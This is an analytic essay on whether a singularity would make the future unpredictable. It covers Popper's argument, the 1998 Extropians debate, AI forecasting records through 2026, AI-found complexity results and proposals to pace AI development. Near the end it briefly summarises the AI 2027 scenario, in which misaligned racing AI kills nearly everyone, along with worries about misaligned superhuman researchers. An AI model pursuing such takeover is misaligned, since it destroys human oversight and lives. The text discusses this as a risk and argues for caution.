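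Yampolskiy's proof concerns an agent's actions, not its results. He accepts that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero knew their programs would try to win, even though they could not tell which moves the programs would play. He even predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same subgoals, which is a bolder claim than Bostrom's. He still concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible. That does not follow from the proof, because a person can know that something is true of every action an agent might take without knowing which one it will take. Nobody can predict all the moves of a strong chess program, but its programmers can make sure that it never plays an illegal one. Making sure that a superintelligence never does anything harmful might be impossible for other reasons, such as the difficulty of defining harm.

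The hardest actions to predict are those that people would not understand even if shown them in advance. Yudkowsky imagines showing a drawing of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century. That person might think of cooling a house with river water, but would not recognise the drawing as a better solution because they don't know the physics that explains why it works.

He could still have predicted that if people in the future wanted cool houses and had far greater technical ability, they would probably manage at least as well as he could with the river. Likewise, a superintelligence that wants something should do at least as well as the best plan people can think of, if it has the means to carry out that plan. This sets a minimum for what it would achieve, but it doesn't set a maximum or predict the side effects. The man could not have predicted, for example, that the chemicals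 in some cooling machines would damage the ozone layer.

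## The objection that the future was never foreseeable, 2006 to 2011

Several writers objected between 2006 and 2011 that if the ordinary growth of knowledge is enough to hide the future, people have always faced a point beyond which they could not predict, so such a point cannot distinguish one event. The engineers who invented air conditioning, for example, were probably no cleverer than people in the eleventh century, but they knew more physics. The objection applies only to people who define the singularity by unpredictability, not to those who mean very fast progress or superhuman minds.

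The objection raises a problem for the argument from definition. If the future is always unpredictable beyond some date, and nobody can say anything informative about the unpredictable, speculation about the 2080s would be pointless even if nobody ever built a thinking machine. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to explain why superintelligence differs from everything else that makes the future hard to predict.

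### Popper's argument

The best-known argument that nobody can foresee history comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. His book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacked theories that claim to discover laws of historical development and to predict the next stage of history from them. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the book, gives the argument from its preface in five steps:

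1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of history that makes predictions as physics does.
5. So historicism fails, because its basic aim is impossible.

Popper's reason for step 2 is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had had a clear idea of how the internet would work, they would already have made the discovery, so it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

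McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, describes two forecasts that new knowledge spoiled. Malthus predicted mass starvation because the population was outgrowing its resources, but he could not know what people would later learn about producing food. Marx predicted that workers in the most advanced capitalist countries would revolt, but publishing this theory gave capitalists new knowledge of what was wrong with their system, and they could change their practices to prevent the revolution.

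Step 2 is right about the content of a discovery, but people can sometimes predict that a discovery will happen. In 1957 nobody knew what the far side of the moon looked like, but people could reasonably predict that somebody would soon send a camera round it, and a Soviet probe photographed it in 1959. Similarly, someone who expects researchers to cure a disease can predict fewer deaths from it without knowing what the cure will be.

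Popper admitted that his reason for step 2 was not a logical proof, but said he had one, which he published in 1982. He concluded that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. So a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries any more than we can foresee ours. Popper's limit applies to any predictor, whereas Vinge's applies to people because they are less intelligent than what they are trying to predict. On Popper's account, superintelligence would make the future harder to predict mainly by making knowledge grow faster.

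Popper did not think he had ruled out every forecast. He said that his argument refutes historical predictions only so far as new knowledge may influence the outcome, and that social scientists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. McDonough's example is an economist who predicts how much a particular tax cut will make the economy grow over the next year. (Mises Wire mentions a defence of Marx on similar lines, which is that he described tendencies and made no unconditional predictions.)

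A scenario has this conditional form. Hanson's argument about the wages of ems, for example, applies only if copies are cheap and nobody limits the copying. A discovery could prevent those conditions from arising, but the reasoning would still be sound. Popper's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to prophecies than to scenarios.

Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, uses Popper to criticize futurists such as Kurzweil. He considers their predictions relevant and worth discussing, but objects to their presenting exponential growth as a scientific law of history. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil's dates. Computing can keep improving at the same pace only if engineers keep finding new ways to improve it, including some that nobody has thought of yet. Kurzweil partly accepted the point in 2006, when he wrote that anyone who extends such a trend must check that technologies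 exist to support it and will not reach their limits. A forecaster can check this for the next few years but can hardly do so for the next forty.

### What already fits the description

In 2011 the computer scientist Nick Szabo wrote that if a singularity is a point past which people cannot predict, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather. He asked what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable future. Few people in the 1440s imagined a society where most people could read, and few in the early 1950s imagined life after the sexual revolution.

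A reader answered that people can predict a great deal about markets and the weather. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, and forecasters know something about their volatility. People who disagree about global warming differ by only a few degrees.

This reply is correct, but the definition still has a problem. If "unpredictable" means unpredictable in detail, it also describes the stock market and nearly everything else that matters to people, so it cannot single out one event. If it means unpredictable in every respect, it does not describe the stock market, but somebody has to show that it would describe the world after superintelligence. The reader thought it would, because nobody could say whether there would be any humans afterwards, or anything at all. He concluded that people should treat the possibilities as equally likely, and that anyone who wanted a better forecast would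 have to work to bring one of them about.

Szabo also distinguished the singularity from earlier upheavals, which he called "unpredictably unpredictable, not predictably unpredictable." People in 1440 did not know that printing would soon make their expectations useless. Believers in the singularity say they know roughly what will spoil their forecasts, and some say when. Szabo meant this as a criticism, but if they were right, the knowledge would be valuable because people could act more cautiously before the change came.

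In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. He said it had the usual features of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, and so unpredictably that even geniuses failed to extrapolate it. Daily life changed enormously, and people embraced their fusion with machines. Vast inhuman systems for processing information appeared, which he identified as markets and bureaucracies.

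Others had made similar claims before. Vinge recalled that someone in the audience at his 1982 talk to an AI conference thought one version of the singularity, in which people and their machines together form a superhuman whole, had happened centuries ago. In a September 1998 post titled "Singularity: been there, done that", Damien Sullivan made a similar case about companies. He had heard that no one person fully understood a Boeing 747, yet Boeing could build them. The head of such a company has an ordinary human mind, but makes decisions that depend on far more work than one mind could do.

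The New Atlantis replied to Shalizi that a singularity that can happen without our noticing "cannot be the Singularity that its worshippers hope for." This is probably true, but it doesn't address whether the future after 1750 was predictable. A stronger reply is that Shalizi's list leaves out superhuman intelligence. He wrote that his markets and bureaucracies calculate ceaselessly but "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Vinge (2010) used this difference to distinguish the singularity from the Industrial Revolution and the development of agriculture. The reply works if the singularity is defined by superhuman intelligence, but anyone who defines it by unpredictability has to accept Shalizi's example or show that the Industrial Revolution was easier to foresee than he thought.

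In an interview that Lightspeed reprinted, Vinge proposed a test to distinguish a future that people failed to foresee from one that they could not understand. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, he could catch up in a day or two with someone explaining our world to him, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. The results of the industrial revolution were unforeseen, but a person from before it could have understood them. Vinge expected the results of superintelligence to be unintelligible to people as they are now.

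This difference answers the claim that nothing new would happen. But the test is about explaining the world afterwards, not predicting it. Twain would have understood a mobile phone within minutes but could not have predicted one in detail.

### The receding horizon

Kevin Kelly argued in the Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that the singularity is an illusion created by how people draw charts. If something doubles every ten years, its 1970 value is at an eighth of the full height on a chart that ends in 2000, and the curve seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge. On a chart that ends in 2030, the 2000 value is at an eighth of the height, and the part that looked steep is nearly flat. He wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was about to happen. Kelly called the singularity "a traveling mirage",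 and in 2026 he republished the essay with a note saying he still held this view.

Kelly is right that no point on an exponential curve is special, so nobody can find the singularity by looking for the steep part. But smooth growth can still reach a level that matters, as Kurzweil pointed out in his reply. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, also in three doublings, and the consequences were far greater. Similarly, something important could happen when machines become more intelligent than people, even if the growth leading up to it is smooth.

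Kelly thought his most important point was that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it. He imagined a group of cavemen round a fire, where one announces that they are all talking and the others assume he is drunk. Kelly expected life to seem ordinary for the next hundred years while a real change built up, which people would recognise only afterwards. He is closer to Vinge than his title suggests, since he also thinks people cannot see the next stage in advance, but he denies that they will experience a break. That may be true of language, which presumably developed slowly, but people notice some great changes immediately, as they did with the atomic bomb in August 1945.

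The idea of a moving horizon was already familiar in 1998. In his commentary for Hanson's debate, Alexander Chislenko wrote that every prediction has an observer, who estimates particular quantities for a certain time ahead. He argued that most people had never tried to understand where technology was taking society, so for them the singularity had already arrived. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and "an ever-elusive position".

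Chislenko also distrusted the quantities futurists chose to plot. They had plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and finally computing. Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to the latest curve. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

On 16 September 1998, the day Hanson gave up on his debate, Michael Lorrey wrote on the Extropians list that the singularity was the horizon of a person's view of the future. He thought people would become more intelligent and see further as they approached it, so they would never reach it. He added that there would still be niches for people who fell behind.

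Den Otter, another member of the list, replied that if the singularity begins when superintelligence emerges, it is a real event at a fixed time, perhaps 30 years away. Lorrey had compared the gap between people and superhuman minds to the gap between technological and less technological societies. Den Otter objected that all humans belong to the same species and share the same basic traits, while superintelligences would be like "a completely alien life form." He was not so sure about the niches.

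Vinge joined in three days later, in a message that Hanson forwarded. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the singularity more as a horizon, and he liked that the word implies continuing change. But he preferred "singularity" for two reasons. The first was the size of the change. Human minds had been flexible enough to cope with past changes in technology, but this one would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

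His second reason was that a horizon implies that the same person keeps travelling towards it. A four-cell embryo develops into a child, but the change is so large that calling the child an enhanced embryo seems wrong. Vinge also thought that minds running on networks of computers might change the idea of a lasting self in strange ways. This is a good answer to Lorrey's optimism, because if whoever understands the world of 2060 is no longer me in any sense I care about, it is little comfort that the horizon kept moving for them.

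Neither reason shows how much a person can predict now. Even if Lorrey is right that people's understanding grows along with the technology, someone deciding today whether to build a superintelligence must rely on today's understanding.

Tim Tyler argued in *Against The Singularity* that forecasts would improve even if human minds did not change, because people keep collecting more data and building better models and bigger computers. He believed that this helps forecasters more than the growing complexity of the world hinders them. He concluded that the point beyond which people cannot predict will keep moving further away and "will never arrive".

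Tyler gives no record of past forecasts to support this. The claim is plausible for the weather, because the atmosphere does not learn from forecasts, but less plausible for the stock market, where a trader who buys a better computer is competing with others who have done the same. A world with superintelligences would probably be more like the market, because the things people were trying to predict would also be using the better tools.

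A forecaster's horizon, the latest year they can say anything useful about, can move later every year and still be reached. The table shows the horizons of three imaginary forecasters. The first can always see 20 years ahead. The second starts with the same 20 years but loses six months of foresight every year. The third can normally see 20 years ahead, but not past an event in 2040.

| Year of forecast | Constant foresight | Shrinking foresight | Barrier in 2040 |
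|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 2020 | 2040 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 2030 | 2050 | 2035 | 2040 |
| 2040 | 2060 | 2040 | 2040 |

Only the first forecaster fits Lorrey's claim that nobody ever reaches the horizon. The second forecaster's horizon also moves later every year, but by 2040 the present has caught up with it. Kelly, Lorrey and Tyler were therefore right that horizons are ordinary and usually move, but this does not show that they always stay far ahead. A company whose planning horizon suddenly fell from 20 years to six months would be in serious trouble, even though it had always had a horizon.

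Vinge had compared the singularity with earlier advances in the 1998 debate, and he did so again in his notes for a computing conference, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*. Vinge (2005) wrote that what follows the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than what followed earlier advances. Showing that earlier advances were also hard to predict does not refute this claim.

### A farmer in 1700 and a forecaster in 2026

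An English farmer in 1700 and a forecaster in December 2026 might each try to describe life 50 years later by listing a few statements that seem safe.

| Subject | The farmer, about 1750 | The forecaster, about 2076 | Could a superintelligence easily upset the forecaster's statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sky | The seasons will come round as they do now. | Halley's comet will have returned in 2061. | No |
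| People's ages | The old people of the village will be those who are young now. | Everyone over 50 will have been born before 2027. | No |
| Work | Most families here will live by farming, with animals to pull the ploughs. | Most adults will work for a living. | Yes |
| Government | A king or queen will reign. | Human beings will run the governments. | Yes |

All four of the farmer's statements would have held in a typical village, though he would have missed many details. He could not have known that the king would be George II, who was born in Hanover, or that a steam engine would be pumping water out of a mine by 1712. The engine is the kind of discovery Popper had in mind, but by 1750 it had hardly affected the lives of the farmer's grandchildren.

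The farmer would have done much worse over three centuries. Equitable Growth's *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”* observes that even in the oldest professions, our ancestors would hardly recognise the pattern and rhythm of working life today. It dates the start of that change to about 1750, when the farmer's forecast ended. He could therefore have predicted working life more than 50 years ahead, but not nearly 300.

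The forecaster can predict events in the sky further ahead than the farmer could. Edmond Halley published his prediction that the comet would return only in 1705, so this is a clear case of knowledge extending the horizon, as Tyler says it does. But the forecaster can't predict as far ahead about work. The farmer could safely assume that his grandchildren would do much the same jobs as he did, and few people would now say that about theirs, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. The horizon has therefore not moved in the same direction for every subject.

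The statements about government differ most. The farmer did not think to say that human beings would still be in charge in 1750, because he had never heard of anything that could change that. The steam engine, the telegraph and the atomic bomb changed much else, but human beings stayed in charge. With a superintelligence they might not, so the forecaster has to say that human beings will run the governments in 2076 if nobody has built a superintelligence by then, or if the people who built one have kept control of it.

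## Forecasts and scenarios tested as AI advanced, 2023 to 2026

Predictions about 2076 depend partly on when somebody builds a superintelligence, and forecasters have now made enough predictions about progress toward it for others to check. Vinge predicted it would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended. In 2010 he thought people might know more than before about the run-up to the singularity, but no more about the world after it. Nearly all the evidence since 2023 concerns the run-up.

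### How the forecasters did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of AI progress with what people had expected. He reports that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who overestimated it, and not by much. Someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

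| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
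| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of expert work | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most, but he did not expect AI to reach 97 per cent until 2030. He blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small gains on hard tests. When a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent, people tend to expect it to keep gaining two points at each step, which would take it to 10 per cent after three more steps. If it keeps doubling instead, it reaches 32 per cent.

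These results count against forecasts that give exact dates. They give much weaker support to the unpredictability claim, because almost all the errors ran in the same direction, and a forecaster can correct for a consistent error. That correction is risky, however. If the forecasts failed because they all missed the same change of trend, the five errors in the table are closer to one mistake than to five independent ones. Simon and Minsky also erred in the opposite direction half a century earlier, so forecasters can't safely assume that AI forecasts are always too slow.

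Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list until about 2054. The list has seven problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and Perelman had already solved one. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. In September 2026, by Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of a solution to a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, partly because he expected a wider gap between AI's ability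 to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt was among the few who had predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

On the broader question of when AI will match people at most work, informed forecasters still disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, asked its members in April and May 2026 about a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

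- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, judged by how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panel forecast the year in which most panellists would agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert answered 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster answered 2047. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that it would happen this century, so someone who held both median views would put the overall chance at 40 per cent by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039.

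The same experts gave, on average, an 11 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would rank with the rise of humankind on a ten-level scale of technological importance. Vinge had made the same comparison. The panel's record on short-range questions should make readers wary of its long-range forecasts. The experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but a new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

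### AI 2027 and what lies past its climax

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is the best-known recent scenario. It describes in detail how AI might develop over the next few years, with enough numbers for readers to check. In the scenario, coding becomes fully automated early in 2027, and automated researchers produce a superintelligence by the end of that year.

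In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. They revised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July. The top score on one coding test was 74.5 per cent by mid-2025, below the 85 per cent they had predicted, while OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the scenario's descriptions held up, including that of AI agents that impress people in demonstrations but bungle ordinary errands.

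If progress is slower than the scenario predicted, its events happen later but in the same order. The scenario allows 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, the same progress takes 32 months, so the scenario's dramatic year would begin at the end of 2027. A scenario can be useful even when its dates are wrong, because readers can see which events have happened, estimate how late the others are, and notice if one happens out of order.

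One of the scenario's predictions, that AI would speed up AI progress, did come true early. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Less than three months earlier, their own forecasts had all put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

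Kokotajlo's dates for two AI milestones moved a good deal during the year. One is an automated coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human programmers. The other, a superhuman AI researcher, is harder to reach, because a company would have to prefer having it and no human researchers to having the world's best human researchers and no AI.

- By April, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain, his median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
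- In August he gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.
- In November he and his colleagues all expected the superhuman researcher during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development down.

A forecaster whose date moves by a year or more in three months does not know the date to within a year. The team had been frank about this. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed the "huge weaknesses" of their original method, which extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI can finish. Nobody knew how long a task an AI must be able to finish before a company could do without programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. Still, the team gave reasons for each revision that other people could check. In November they also put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between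 35 and 65 per cent. Half a year earlier, the expert panel had given a 20 per cent chance by 2039 for a milestone no more demanding in ability.

All of this concerns the period before superintelligence. After superintelligence arrives, *AI 2027* splits into two endings and follows them for only a few more years. In one, the leading American company slows down and builds systems that people can supervise, and a small group ends up with enormous power. In the other, the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the machines kill nearly everybody. *AI 2027* bases these endings mainly on reasoning about the goals the machines would have and how fast they could build factories and robots, much as Bostrom reasoned from a superintelligence's values in 1998. Accurate forecasts of coding scores and revenue lend little support to that reasoning.

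### Altman's horizon and the pace of institutions

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" by saying that humanity was already past the event horizon. He thought that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. Mathematical results from autumn 2026 bear out the first forecast.

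This would be inconsistent if the event horizon stood for the unpredictability claim, but Altman seems to mean something closer to the physics, where a traveller notices nothing odd on crossing the horizon and cannot turn back. He was describing a change that nobody can now stop and that feels ordinary from day to day. He also predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, living among machines he expected to be far more capable than they are. That prediction assumes people will be alive and free to swim, which depends on what the machines do, and neither the image nor the dates address that.

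In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect the pace at which AI changes society to depend more on people and institutions than on what AI can do. If they are right, AI's effects will be easier to predict than its abilities, because habits, laws and firms change slowly and leave records. Todd's scores give this view some support, since nearly everyone underestimated what AI could do, but he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this point.

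We cannot tell from recent experience how far this goes, because a long delay followed by a sudden change would have looked the same until now. The position is also strongest while people make the decisions. A hospital takes years to adopt a new system because doctors, managers and insurers must each agree. An automated laboratory that designs its own successor needs far fewer people to agree. The speed-up METR estimated was also inside an AI company, where institutional delays are shortest.

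### A limit on computation that fell

In the 1998 debate, Nielsen argued that limits on computation let people predict something about any future mind, however clever. One of the best-known supposed limits turned out to be false in October 2026.

It concerned a problem called 3-SAT. A formula contains n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses with three entries each, such as "x or y or not z". The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Checking all the choices takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods existed, but their running times still had an exponent proportional to n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is the same number greater than zero for all methods.

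OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. The theorist Lance Fortnow described it two days later on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT, leaving aside factors that matter less, in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

where the O allows for a constant multiplier. Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c that anyone might choose. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a multiplier of one, it is 0.66 when n is 2^100, 0.13 when n is 2^10,000 and 0.02 when n is 2^1,000,000.

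Specialists had not expected this. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that computer scientists would probably not disprove such assumptions soon, though nobody could be completely confident in the stronger ones. The hypothesis lasted another ten years, so this was a respectable forecast. Gasarch had recorded his beliefs about four such conjectures, and in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), he reported that three had been disproved within about a month and that AI had proved the fourth. One of the disproved conjectures was that no method can find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers in appreciably fewer than n² steps. Anthropic's AI reduced the number of steps to n^1.9992.

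Gasarch believed the three that were later disproved partly because many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, which he said was not mathematical evidence. His other reason was his own opinion. Decades of failure by talented people is good evidence that something is hard for people, but much weaker evidence that it is hard for a superintelligence that does mathematics better than they do. Anyone who used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to predict what a superintelligence could not compute was partly extrapolating from the limits of human mathematicians.

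AI's progress did not affect proved limits on computation, such as the time hierarchy theorem from the 1960s, on which Nielsen's example rested. It is still unknown whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (the P versus NP question). Fortnow pointed out that the new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

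Theorists had used the hypothesis to derive hundreds of other results about what computers cannot do quickly, and they have now based most of these on a safer assumption. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove that a 1990 conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, is equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The October algorithms are far slower than this, and many of the old results survive with a tiny loss in the exponent. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproved, and Brunner and colleagues discuss weaker hypotheses in case it fails.

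If somebody had predicted in 2020 that no computer would soon be able to solve the hardest 3-SAT problems with a million variables, that practical forecast would have survived October. The conjecture covered formulas of every size, and it failed at sizes far beyond a million variables. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin (2026) improved the analysis of Anthropic's version in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, but still estimated that it would overtake the best existing methods on general formulas only beyond 2^8,600,000,000 variables.

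### Whether people could follow the machine's proof

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens of text, perhaps ten million words. People then worked with Claude to make the paper more readable. The site that hosts it labels each paper by how well humans understand it, and the label for this one is "some parts".

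Other people were catching up almost at once. By 28 October the mathematicians Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that gave up some of the speed for simplicity. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. They used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and formalise their sketches, but *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own.

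Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that a person might follow every step of a superior mind's reasoning without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls having that experience with a human proof. As a student in 1985, he spent many hours checking every line of a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad, but when his supervisor asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof.

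By this standard, the simpler proofs of October and November are good evidence of understanding. A person can check a proof line by line without knowing why it works, but they need to see which parts matter to replace it with a shorter one. The simpler proofs also support Hanson's view that comprehension depends mostly on how much one has learned, at least for this kind of machine.

Several things made the task easier than it might be with other products of a superior mind. People had already stated the question, so everybody knew what a solution would look like. A proof can always be divided into steps small enough for a person or a program to check. Anthropic's paper also builds on existing mathematics, with 92 references, most of them to work by people. A plan for reorganising an economy would have none of these advantages, and the economy might change before anybody had written an elementary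 version of the plan.

It is also unclear how typical this result is. OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on 6 October, and in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch says that most of them, perhaps all, were hard even for experts to read. He expects people to understand them eventually but repeats that it "will take time". The best mathematicians began with the most famous results, and nobody knows how many of the others will get the same attention.

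People can also understand a result they failed to predict, as with Mark Twain and the mobile phone. In January 2026 Gasarch thought the Unique Games Conjecture, the only one of his four still unproved, would take another 10 to 20 years to prove. It took about seven months. In Computational Complexity's *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), he discusses the old problem of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey had used a network of 1,581 points to show that four are not enough. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had ruled out five, he assumed its AI had searched for a bigger network. The AI had used an entirely different approach, but he could explain it in a few lines.

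### What proposals to pace AI assume

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In November, Lifland and colleagues went further, calling for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, before anyone builds a superhuman AI researcher.

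Proposals for pacing AI development assume that extra months would improve the result, because some work done beforehand, such as research on alignment or better protection against theft, makes a good outcome more likely. Someone could want a delay without assuming this, simply because they prefer the present to an unknown future, but anyone who does assume it has rejected the strict unpredictability claim. Bostrom observed that under that claim, nobody would have a reason to steer. Lifland and colleagues think extra time would help because they believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would be extremely dangerous, and that China could probably steal the recipe for building it.

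These claims may be wrong, and critics can dispute them one at a time. One might argue that alignment research goes faster with more capable models to study, so a pause would waste time. Another might argue that a pause would mostly help whichever laboratory ignored it. Both objections are forecasts about how the approach affects the outcome, so the critics also need some foresight to make them.

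Pacing also requires forecasting dates, and the record there is worrying. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's even-odds date for the superhuman researcher was more than two years away. By November the team expected it within about fourteen months. A government that began planning a two-year negotiation in August would have found three months later that it had probably started too late. This is an argument for rules that depend on what the systems can do instead of rules that begin on a fixed date, because they need good measurements more than good long-range forecasts. One such rule would be a mandatory wait once AI speeds up research by some measured amount.

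If the forecasts succeeded as warnings, they would also be hard to score. Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman researcher in 2027 only if nobody substantially slows development. If governments heed the warning and no such researcher appears that year, nobody will be able to say whether the forecast was right, because its condition will not have been met. Von Foerster's doomsday equation had the same difficulty, though it gave readers more time to act.

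### Why strong superhumanity is still untested

The AI of 2026 is superhuman at some things. It found in weeks what mathematicians had missed for decades. But Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems people gave it and brought P versus NP no closer to a solution. Specialists have begun to understand and simplify its successful arguments. This is roughly what one would expect from an extremely fast and well-read mathematician, which would be near Vinge's weak superhumanity in one field. A strongly superhuman mind is supposed to be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, so one would not expect specialists to be able to simplify its arguments.

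Only a lasting failure to understand a machine's results would count as evidence for a mind of that kind. One baffling proof would not be enough, since Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several celebrated proofs by humans. Stronger evidence would be a large body of results that keep working when people check them, but that no specialist can explain after years of effort, even with the machine's help. Nothing released so far has been available for even one year, so the test has hardly started.

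The forecasting records also cannot settle whether a singularity would limit prediction. Every forecast that Todd and the *AI 2027* team scored was about a world in which people wrote the tests, owned the companies and counted the revenue. The forecasters did moderately well on the direction of change and badly on its speed. Forecasts about the decade after a superintelligence have no comparable record, and if the worse ending of *AI 2027* came true, no people would be alive to check them.
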